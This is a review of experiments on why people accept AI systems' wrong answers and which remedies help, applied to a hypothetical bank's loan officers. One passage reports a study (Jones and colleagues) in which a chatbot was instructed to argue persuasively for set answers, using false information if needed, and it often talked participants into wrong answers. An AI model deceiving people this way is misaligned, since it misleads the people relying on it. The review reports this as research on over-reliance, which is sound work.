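People may notice an AI's error and still let it stand because correcting it is a nuisance. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Bias in the Loop* with 2,784 online workers. Each worker saw ten tables from company reports, each with a greenhouse gas emissions figure that an AI had supposedly extracted from it. The researchers had prepared the figures by hand and planted errors in some of them, such as a figure from the wrong year. All workers had to mark wrong figures, and half also had to enter the right ones.

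The second group marked fewer values as wrong. They let more errors through but made fewer needless corrections, and their overall accuracy was slightly higher, at 68% against 66%. This difference disappeared once the researchers controlled for workers' characteristics and the time they took. Taken together, the results do not clearly show that people relied on the AI to save effort.

Requiring people to enter a replacement value when they reject an AI's answer could make them miss more of its errors but also reject fewer of its correct answers. Objecting takes more work, so people let doubtful cases pass. They also have to look for a better number, and some will discover that the AI's was right. The result for a bank would depend on how accurate its AI is. As an invented example, suppose that a similar rule makes officers miss 4 more of every 100 AI errors but wrongly reject 10 fewer of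 every 100 correct answers. If the AI is right on 90% of files, the rule prevents an average of 9 needless rejections per 100 files and lets through 0.4 more errors. If the AI is right on only 20% of files, the rule prevents 2 needless rejections and lets through 3.2 more errors. A bank that loses a lot of money from each missed error might reject the rule even with the better AI.

Beck and colleagues also found that workers with a less favourable attitude to AI were more accurate. These workers caught more errors but also changed more correct values. Such suspicion improves accuracy when most of the AI's answers are wrong, and in this experiment the AI was wrong in four of the seven tables that counted towards the score. If the AI had been right 95% of the time, the same workers might have had the lowest scores.

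### Effort recorded and effort inferred

Beck and colleagues recorded how long people spent on each screen, which is unusual. Workers took an average of 71 seconds on each of the first three tables and 48 seconds on each of the rest. They spent almost the same time on wrong values (54 seconds) as on correct ones (55 seconds). But the analysis doesn't compare times between workers who had to enter a correction and those who didn't, so it can't show whether the first group looked less carefully or looked just as carefully but reported less.

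Time is also an imperfect measure of checking, because a person can spend it confused by the table instead of comparing the right cells. Total time had almost no direct correlation with accuracy. After the researchers controlled for other differences, slower workers caught more errors but also made more needless corrections.

*Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) finds that generative AI reduced both the time students spent on maths problems and the knowledge they retained, and interprets this as surrender. The shorter time is direct evidence that students did less work, but it doesn't show whether they checked the AI's answers. In *Surrendering and Reclaiming Judgment* (2026), software engineering students in focus groups said they had stopped evaluating the information and code that AI gave them. Some turned to AI even more when they got stuck, and one felt ashamed of depending on it.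 These accounts are directly about checking, but the Olympic experiment showed that people are not always good judges of their own reliance.

| Study | Effort | Checking | Later work without AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shaw and Nave | Inferred from answers | Inferred from answers | Not tested |
| Marcoccia and colleagues | Not measured | Not measured | Not tested |
| Beck and colleagues | Time per screen | Inferred from errors caught | Not tested |
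| *Faster Completion, Less Learning* | Study time | Not measured | Knowledge retained |
| *Surrendering and Reclaiming Judgment* | Not measured | Students' own accounts | Not tested |
| Liu and colleagues | Problems skipped | Not measured | Problems solved and skipped |

### Working alone afterwards

Liu and colleagues tested how people perform after AI help is removed. They recruited 1,222 people for three randomised experiments, two with fraction problems and one with reading comprehension questions from practice material for a college entrance exam. One group worked with GPT-5 in a sidebar, and the other had no AI at any point. GPT-5 was given each problem in advance, along with the solution in the fraction experiments, so participants could get the answer by asking. After about ten minutes, the sidebar disappeared without warning, and everyone tried three more problems alone.

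| Experiment | People analysed | Solved, no AI before | Solved, AI before | Skipped, no AI before | Skipped, AI before |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First (fractions) | 305 | 74% | 57% | 11% | 20% |
| Second (fractions) | 585 | 77% | 71% | 7% | 10% |
| Third (reading) | 168 | 89% | 76% | 1% | 8% |

The largest gap, found in the first experiment, is the least trustworthy. Liu and colleagues excluded people who had solved fewer than three of the 12 practice problems, but those with the AI could pass that test by copying its answers. This excluded 43 of the 163 people who worked alone and only 6 of the 191 who had the AI. The experiment therefore compared nearly everyone in the AI group with the more able or motivated part of the other group. If none of the excluded people could have solved any of the final problems, including them would give both groups a solve rate of about 55%.

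The researchers recognised this flaw, and in the second experiment they screened people with three easy problems before anyone saw the AI. This time they excluded similar shares of both groups. They also gave the group without AI a sidebar of worked examples and removed it before the final problems, so that both groups lost a source of help. The gap in solved problems shrank from 17 points to about 6, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 1 to 12. The difference in skipping was no longer statistically significant (p = 0.24).

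Skipping is the direct measure of persistence, because all participants knew that a wrong answer carried no penalty. The evidence is mixed. The difference in skipping was clear in the reading experiment and uncertain in the second fraction experiment. There was also a difference in the first fraction experiment, but the exclusions may have produced it. In the reading experiment, "skipped" also included any answer given in under five seconds, which is too fast to have read the texts.

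The solve rate reflects both ability and willingness, since a skipped problem counted as unsolved. In the second experiment, people who had used the AI solved about 79% of the problems they attempted, and the others solved about 83%. In the reading experiment, the figures were about 83% and 90%. Skipping could account for up to about half of each gap in the solve rate. People who had used the AI also seem to have been less successful when they tried, although people who skip may differ from those who don't.

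Liu and colleagues write that AI assistance "impairs" unassisted performance, but they compared the AI group with people who had just spent ten minutes practising the same kind of problem. The AI group may have only missed that practice, without losing any ability. A third group that spent the ten minutes on something unrelated would help to tell missed practice from a harmful effect of the AI itself. Missed practice would be reason enough for concern at a bank training new officers, but an experienced officer with nothing left to learn from routine files would be worse off only if the AI itself had a harmful effect.

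How people used the AI seemed to matter. In the second experiment, 61% said they had mainly asked for answers, 27% had asked for hints or explanations, and 12% had not used it:

| Use of the AI | Solved afterwards | Skipped afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Mainly for answers | 65% | 13% |
| For hints or explanations | 76% | 5% |
| Not at all | 89% | 7% |
| No AI available | 77% | 7% |

Participants chose how to use the AI, so Liu and colleagues accept that comparisons between those who asked for hints and those who asked for answers may not be causal. Participants who had the AI but never used it worked without help, just like the group that had no AI, yet they solved 12 percentage points more of the final problems. They were most likely better at fractions or more motivated to begin with. The groups had not differed significantly on the three screening problems, but those were probably too easy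 to reveal such differences.

The researchers propose that quick answers change people's sense of how long a problem should take, so that working alone feels harder afterwards. The experiments didn't test this explanation. Participants might also have been annoyed at losing a useful tool, or have seen little point in struggling with fractions for a fixed payment. If annoyance was the cause, the effect could fade within minutes, while a changed sense of effort might grow with daily use. Everyone worked on the final problems immediately after losing access to the AI, so the results can't distinguish annoyance from a changed sense of effort.

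## Choosing and testing a countermeasure

A bank that finds its loan officers accepting wrong recommendations could have them make their own decision before they see the AI's recommendation, tell them how past files turned out, or pay them for accuracy. These remedies address different problems, and any of them might also lead officers to reject good recommendations. The bank therefore has to find out what is going wrong, choose a remedy for that problem, and test it on both files where the AI is right and files where it is wrong.

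### Matching the remedy to the error

Agreement rates don't reveal why officers accept wrong recommendations, but other checks can:

| What goes wrong | How to find out | Possible remedies |
|---|---|---|
| Officers stop studying the file once they have the AI's answer | Give the same files to officers without the AI and see whether they do better on its errors | An answer before the AI's, or a delay |
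| Officers misjudge the AI's accuracy or their own | Ask them to estimate both | Correct answers after each decision, accurate figures, warnings |
| Officers can't tell which files the AI gets wrong | Compare their choices with the best possible ones at the same rate of agreement | A label or display for each file |
| Earlier files influence the current decision | Put the same file at different points in the queue | A different order, or a second review |
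| The wording of a question changes the AI's advice | Send the AI both wordings | Probabilities in a standard form |
| Officers see errors but have little reason to correct them | Make corrections easier and see whether officers report more errors | Less work per correction, or payment for accuracy |

Among the remedies already discussed, warnings about AI errors had mixed results, while a standard form for probabilities made advice more consistent. Rastogi and colleagues found that extra time on uncertain cases did little unless a label explained why the time was added.

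Language models may also be able to predict who is about to make a biased choice. In *Predicting Biased Human Decision-Making with Large Language Models in Conversational Settings*, Pilli and Nallur (2026) had 1,648 people work through classic decision problems in a chat. The problems tested either framing or status quo bias, the tendency to stay with the current option. A demanding conversation beforehand made some effects stronger. Language models that read the conversation predicted individual choices better in several problems, though the results were mixed. A bank might use such predictions to decide when an officer needs help, but it would still have to show that the help improves decisions.

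### When a remedy does more harm than good

Suppose a remedy makes officers accept fewer of the AI's wrong answers, but also fewer of its correct ones. With the accuracy formula for yes-no decisions, the results might look like this:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Correct AI answers accepted | 95% | 88% |
| Wrong AI answers accepted | 70% | 50% |
| Team accuracy if the AI is 60% accurate | 69.0% | 72.8% |
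| Team accuracy if the AI is 80% accurate | 82.0% | 80.4% |

The remedy looks good at first. Out of every 100 wrong AI answers, officers accept 20 fewer, and out of every 100 correct ones, they accept only 7 fewer. But a good AI gives many more right answers than wrong ones. If p is the AI's accuracy, the remedy gains 0.20 × (1 − p) and loses 0.07 × p. These are equal at

p = 0.20 / (0.20 + 0.07) = 0.74

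so the remedy raises accuracy if the AI is right less than about 74% of the time and lowers it if the AI is right more often.

The break-even point moves if some errors cost more than others. If accepting a wrong answer costs the bank five times as much as rejecting a correct one, the remedy saves the bank money as long as the AI is less than about 93% accurate. The bank with the 80% accurate AI should then adopt the remedy, even though its officers will make more mistakes in total.

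A remedy can also stop being useful when the AI improves. A bank might introduce one for a weak system and keep it after switching to a much better system. In this example, officers using the remedy do worse than the AI alone once the AI is more than 81% accurate, while officers without the remedy do worse once it is more than 86% accurate. Both figures assume that officers keep accepting the same shares of right and wrong answers, which they might not do if they noticed the improvement.

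### Making people think before they accept

A common remedy is to explain the AI's answer, in the hope that people will notice bad reasoning. *Explainability does not mitigate the negative impact of incorrect AI advice* (Cecil, Lermer and colleagues, 2024) tested this in a hiring task. Across five experiments, 1,403 students and human-resources employees checked résumés against a list of criteria. For participants who received AI advice, it was correct on 75% of the résumés. In three of the experiments, some participants also saw an explanation, which was either a heatmap that coloured the words the AI had treated as important or a chart of how far the candidate met each criterion.

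In those three experiments, people were right 71% to 73% of the time without advice, 77% to 78% with correct advice and 61% to 63% with wrong advice. Explanations raised overall accuracy by only 0.7 to 1.7 percentage points. Cecil and colleagues found that explanations did not reduce the harm from wrong advice.

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, suggest that people follow an AI based on a general impression of how good it is and rarely study each explanation. The study tested cognitive forcing functions, which interrupt a quick judgement and push the person to think at the moment of decision. Medicine already uses checklists and diagnostic time-outs for this purpose.

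Participants looked at photos of meals. They had to pick the ingredient with the most carbohydrates and replace it with something similar in flavour but lower in carbohydrates. A simulated AI listed the ingredients it had recognised and suggested replacements. In a quarter of the meals, it missed the ingredient with the most carbohydrates and suggested replacing another one.

There were three forcing designs. In one, people answered first and could change their answer after seeing the AI's. In another, they waited 30 seconds for the AI's suggestion, and in the third they had to click a button to see it. The comparison designs showed the suggestion and an explanation immediately. Each of the 199 participants used two designs, and some worked without AI for part of the study. These were the shares who picked the right ingredient to remove:

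| | No AI | Suggestion and explanation at once | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| All meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Meals where the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Meals where the AI was right (calculated from the other rows) | 40% | 72% | 67% |

Forcing reduced the share of wrong suggestions that people followed from 64% to 48%, but they still did much worse on the AI's errors than people who had no AI. Forcing also didn't significantly improve accuracy over all meals, possibly because its gains and losses nearly cancelled out. In the last row, forcing gained 19 points where the AI was wrong but may have lost about 5 where it was right. At those rates, it would break even with an AI that was about 79% accurate, and the AI in the experiment was 75% accurate. The 5-point loss is a rough estimate, however, and the data are also compatible with no loss.

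Buçinca and colleagues report that people gave the least favourable ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance most, though the direct comparison shows smaller differences than this suggests. People rated the forcing designs as more complex (2.95 out of 5 against 2.64). They also trusted the AI slightly less (3.72 against 3.91) and were slightly less keen to use the system often (3.62 against 3.78), but neither of these two differences was significant. They did not find the task more difficult.

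The evidence for a larger trade-off is correlational. People who trusted or liked the system less did better when the AI was wrong. People may dislike a design because it makes them think harder, but those who catch an AI's mistakes also have good reason to trust it less.

The researchers also checked whether forcing mainly helped people who enjoy mental effort. When the AI was wrong, the share of these people who chose both the right ingredient to remove and the right replacement rose from 2% to 11%. Among the others, it rose from 3% to 6%, which was not a significant change. But both groups improved by similar amounts at choosing the ingredient to remove, from 8% to 29% in the first group and from 9% to 26% in the second. A bank should check whether a remedy helps only some of its officers, but this experiment is weak evidence that forcing does.

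A more recent test gives less reason to make people answer first. Introzzi (2025), in *Enhancing Human-AI Collaboration*, compared people who saw an AI's advice from the start with people who saw it after giving their own answer. Accuracy gains and reliance on the AI were similar in both designs. The re-analyses by Guo and colleagues and by Schoeffer and colleagues had found that answering first changed how often people followed the AI but didn't help them choose when to follow it.

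The tasks may explain some of the difference. In the meal experiment, people could find the AI's error by comparing its list of ingredients with the photo, so making them look helped. An officer who has the same facts as the AI and no better way of interpreting them may gain little from looking harder.

### Showing who is more likely to be right

Many systems show how confident the AI is. People can then see when the AI is weak, but not whether they would do better themselves. In *Who Should I Trust*, Ma, Lei and colleagues (2023) estimated, for each case, how likely the AI and the person were to be right. They didn't rely on people's own confidence ratings, because in a small preliminary study these had been unrelated to accuracy.

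The task was to predict whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year from five facts, such as age and occupation. Each participant first judged 20 people without help. A program turned these answers into a set of if-then rules that described how the participant seemed to decide, and the participant could correct the rules. For each new case, the program found the ten most similar cases with known answers and checked how many the rules got right. It then calculated

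person's chance of being right = average of [w × c + (1 − w) × 0.5]

where c is 1 if the rules give the right answer for a similar case and 0 if they don't. The weight w is 2 / (2 + d), where d is the distance between that case and the new one. An identical case counts fully, and a very distant one counts as a coin toss.

Suppose the rules are right on eight of the ten cases, and all ten are at a distance of 2, which gives each a weight of 0.5. The person's estimated chance of being right is then 65%. The program treats the person as stronger if the AI is 60% confident, and the AI as stronger if it is 70% confident. Greater distance moves the person's estimate towards 50% but doesn't change the AI's confidence, so the method can underrate a skilled person when there are few similar cases.

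In a test with 30 people, when either the person or the AI was right but not both, the method picked the right one in 76% of cases. A simple threshold on the AI's confidence did so in 67%.

Ma and colleagues tried three ways of using the estimates. The first displayed both chances next to the AI's answer. The second changed the order: people answered first if they were the stronger party, but saw the AI's answer first if the AI was stronger. This deliberately used anchoring to draw people towards the AI when it was more likely to be right. The third always showed an explanation but hid the AI's answer when the person was stronger. These were the results for 289 people on 20 cases, where the AI alone was right 70% of the time:

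| Group | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| People alone | 72.1% |
| AI's answer with its confidence | 72.0% |
| Both chances displayed | 75.8% |
| Order changed | 76.7% |
| AI's answer sometimes hidden | 75.4% |

Changing the order gave significantly better results than showing the AI's confidence (p = 0.027). The other two methods also did better than showing confidence, but the differences fell just short of significance (p = 0.078 for each). Changing the order raised accuracy by 4.6 points compared with people working alone (95% confidence interval roughly 1 to 8).

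The improvement came from cases where the AI was wrong. When it was right, people in the new groups agreed with it about as often as people who saw only its answer and confidence. That is what a good remedy should do. However, when the AI was right but unsure, people who sometimes had its answer hidden did worse than those who always saw it with its confidence.

The experiment doesn't show that anchoring caused any of these results. People agreed with the AI more often when the program rated it as stronger, but they did so with all three methods, including the one that only displayed the two chances. Because no group always answered first, we also can't tell whether people benefited from the program's estimates or just from having to answer first on some of the cases. The gains also depend on only six AI errors, since everyone judged the same 20 cases.

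Using anchoring on purpose is risky because the program can wrongly rate the AI as stronger and encourage people to accept an answer they might otherwise have questioned. Displaying the two chances is more open, but people can ignore them, as a quarter of those who saw them said they did. About a third said they followed whichever party had the higher chance. People also found this display and the changing order more complex than seeing only the AI's confidence, but their trust and satisfaction did not differ significantly.

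### Correcting for earlier decisions

Loan officers who work through a queue may also be influenced by their own last few decisions, whether or not they use an AI. Echterhoff, Yarmand and McAuley (2022), in *AI-Moderated Decision-Making*, developed two methods for dealing with this. They had 26,174 decisions by 117 reviewers of applications to a graduate programme, and collected 3,570 by 90 online workers, who read product reviews and said whether the product interested them.

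The first method corrects decisions after they are made. A statistical model predicts the right decision for each item without knowing the order in which the reviewer saw them. A formula then estimates the probability that the reviewer was biased, based on how many decisions they had made since last accepting something. The method randomly treats the reviewer as biased with that probability, and when it does, the model can change the decision. This raised agreement with the final admissions decisions by about 2 points and with the products' star ratings by about 5.

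The second method changes the order of the items. A neural network estimates how much past decisions are influencing the reviewer, and another algorithm uses this estimate to choose the next item. The researchers tested the method only on product reviews, because they thought it unethical to experiment on real applicants. Compared with a random order, it raised agreement with the star ratings by about 7 points, while simply alternating between strong and weak items raised it by 3.

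It's less clear that either method reduced anchoring. Echterhoff and colleagues measure bias as the correlation between the number of decisions since the last acceptance and the current decision, with acceptance coded as 1. The correlation was −0.25 for admissions and −0.22 for product reviews, so people were less likely to accept after a long run of rejections. But differences between reviewers could produce the same result. Suppose one reviewer accepts half of all items, another accepts a tenth, and neither is influenced by earlier decisions. The stricter reviewer has longer runs of rejections and also accepts less often. If both make the same large number of decisions, the correlation across all of them is −0.22.

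The negative correlation also conflicts with the researchers' own example, in which a reviewer who has seen many weak applicants is more likely to accept a borderline one. That would be a contrast effect, which pushes a judgement away from what came before. *BiasEye* (2024), which presents a tool for screening applications, notes that earlier applications can influence later decisions in either direction. A bank that wanted to correct the influence would first need to know its direction, which it could find by placing copies of the same file at random points in the queue.

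The gains in agreement have other possible explanations too. The admissions model was trained on the final decisions and matched them 98% of the time, so replacing almost any of the reviewers' decisions with the model's would have raised agreement, whether or not the reviewer was biased. A fair test would compare the method with using the model's decision in the same number of randomly chosen cases. In the other task, someone who had no interest in a highly rated product counted as disagreeing with the correct answer, although they had made no mistake.

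The published formula for changing decisions is also puzzling, because it can turn a rejection into an acceptance but not the reverse. It therefore can't improve accuracy on products that people should have rejected, yet the reported accuracy on badly rated products rose from 81% to 87%. Either the formula contains an error or the researchers used a different rule.

A bank could still use the first method more cautiously. Echterhoff and colleagues suggest using it to flag decisions for a second review instead of changing them.

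### Telling people the correct answers

Officers who misjudge an AI's accuracy need evidence about it. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) studied whether people can get that evidence by talking to the AI or need someone to tell them the correct answers.

In four experiments, people answered 30 two-option questions about science, logic and probability, then discussed five of them with an adviser. In the first three experiments, the adviser was a chatbot told to argue for a particular answer as persuasively as it could, using false information if necessary. Depending on the group, it argued for the right answer in all, none or, in some experiments, half of the first four conversations. In the fifth, it always disagreed with the person.

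In the first experiment, participants learned the correct answer after each conversation. In the last conversation, 95% adopted the chatbot's answer if it had always been right before, and 61% did so if it had always been wrong. In the second experiment, participants never learned the correct answers, and the chatbot's record made no difference. It persuaded 90% of people if it had always been right and 89% if it had always been wrong.

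The third experiment is the best test because the researchers randomly decided who would learn the correct answers. They also made the chatbot's job harder. The last question was one that the person had answered correctly and with great confidence (95% on average), and the chatbot argued for the wrong answer. These were the shares of people who adopted it:

| | Chatbot always right before | Chatbot always wrong before |
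|---|---|---|
| People learned the correct answers | 67% | 21% |
| People did not learn them | 38% | 48% |

With feedback, people relied much less on a chatbot that had always been wrong. Without feedback, they did not (38% versus 48%, not a significant difference). But feedback also made people more likely to accept a wrong answer from a chatbot that had been right until then, raising the acceptance rate from 38% to 67%. With about 50 people in each group, the 95% confidence interval for this increase is roughly 10 to 48 percentage points. A bank that gave its officers feedback on a good AI could therefore make them worse at catching its occasional errors.

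Accepting that wrong answer was not necessarily over-reliance. The researchers had chosen the first four questions so that people answered two correctly and two incorrectly, and felt sure about all of them. From the feedback, people learned that their own confident answers were right only half the time while the chatbot was right every time, so it was sensible to follow the chatbot the next time they disagreed with it. But the 21% who still followed a chatbot that had been wrong all four times had good reason not to.

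People could judge the chatbot to some extent without feedback. In the first four conversations of the third experiment, when the chatbot disagreed with them, it persuaded them 81% of the time if it was right and 48% if it was wrong. They seem to have noticed some bad arguments without concluding that the chatbot was unreliable. When the chatbot gave only one-line answers, with no argument, people were no better at rejecting the wrong ones.

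The fourth experiment compared chatbots with human advisers, and all participants received feedback. In the last conversation, a chatbot that had always been right persuaded 90% of people, and one that had been right half the time persuaded 55%. For human advisers, the figures were 51% and 45%, not a significant difference. Jones and colleagues suggest that people may see past performance as a better guide to future performance for an AI than for a human.

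Feedback is harder to provide at a bank. A loan officer may wait years to learn whether a borrower repays, and never learns whether a declined applicant would have repaid. The bank can mix old files with known outcomes into the queue and show officers the outcome right after they decide. The old files should be similar to current ones, or officers will learn how good the AI is on the wrong kind of file. Officers also can't learn from old files how often the bank wrongly declines people, since the bank knows outcomes only for people who received loans.

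### Payment and pressure

If officers accept wrong answers because they aren't trying hard enough, paying them for accuracy should help. *Raising the Stakes* tested this with hotel reviews, which participants classified as genuine or fake. They answered, saw the AI's prediction and answered again. The AI was wrong about half of the reviews, and participants weren't told the correct answers during the task.

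Of the 85 people whose answers counted, 40 received fixed pay. For the other 45, each mistake took $0.80 from a $2 bonus in one half of the task and $0.10 from a $1 bonus in the other half.

Accuracy hardly changed, at 48% with fixed pay and 49% with the bonus, although the paper's subtitle says that pressure improves decisions. People facing the large penalty were more likely than those on fixed pay to switch to the AI's answer when it was right and they were wrong (p = 0.008), but no better at resisting it when it was wrong (p = 0.995). People facing the small penalty were worse at resisting wrong answers than those on fixed pay (p = 0.013). The paper's finding that people resisted wrong advice better when the stakes were high than when they were low therefore doesn't show an improvement over fixed pay.

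A second experiment added explanations that highlighted the words behind each prediction. Accuracy stayed at 49%, and people facing the small penalty were again worse at resisting wrong advice than people on fixed pay.

Introzzi also found that higher stakes made people take longer without noticeably improving their final judgements. A more competent adviser improved people's use of advice more than higher stakes did. By contrast, in Shaw and Nave's puzzles, people who received payment and feedback rejected more of the chatbot's wrong answers. In Marcoccia and colleagues' study, paid participants asked the AI less often and got more answers right.

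One explanation is that extra effort helps only when people can use it to reach a better answer. Someone who spends longer on a bat-and-ball puzzle can check the sum, but spending longer on a hotel review may not help them tell whether it is fake, and people in that experiment did no better than chance. This could also explain why incentives reduced anchoring in the bus task but not with the wheel of fortune.

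This explanation is plausible but untested. Shaw and Nave gave people payment and feedback together, so feedback may have caused much of the effect. The experiments also differed in the size of the payment and in whether people could avoid consulting the AI. To test the explanation, researchers could offer the same payment for two versions of a task that differ in whether people can check the AI's answer. Beck and colleagues' emissions task would suit this, since researchers could give some people the full company table and others only part of it.

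This suggests that a bank should make sure officers can check income figures before it offers them a bonus for catching errors. If the payslips aren't in the file, the bonus may only make officers slower.

### Running the test

The bank should randomly assign officers to work with or without the remedy and record separately how often they accept the AI's right and wrong answers. It can then weight the two rates by how often the AI is right and wrong in real use. An overall result from a test in which the AI is wrong half the time is a poor guide to a system that is wrong on one file in ten, because a remedy that makes people reject more answers will score better when more of the answers are wrong.

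Adding AI errors to the test is still useful, since otherwise there may be too few to measure, but they should be errors the AI actually made on past files. Artificial errors may be easier to spot, as with the reversed predictions in Rastogi and colleagues' first experiment. Officers may also become suspicious if they see too many.

The size of the test depends on what the bank wants to know. In the break-even example, for an 80% chance of detecting the fall in acceptance from 70% to 50%, the bank would need about 90 decisions per group on files where the AI is wrong. Detecting the fall from 95% to 88% would take about 245 decisions per group on files where the AI is right. Detecting the resulting change in overall accuracy would take about 1,500 files per group if the AI is 60% accurate, and 6,600 if it is 80% accurate. These figures apply only if every decision is independent. Officers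 differ from one another, so the real numbers would be higher.

A test can therefore be large enough to show that a remedy makes officers reject more wrong answers, but far too small to show whether their decisions have improved. A bank that relies on the first result alone could easily adopt a harmful remedy. It should at least calculate the break-even accuracy from both rates, with a margin of error, and check whether the AI's accuracy is above or below it.

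The remedy also takes time the bank could use in other ways. A 30-second wait on each of 10,000 files adds up to 83 hours. The test could include a third group that spends the same hours on second reviews of the files where the AI's confidence is lowest.
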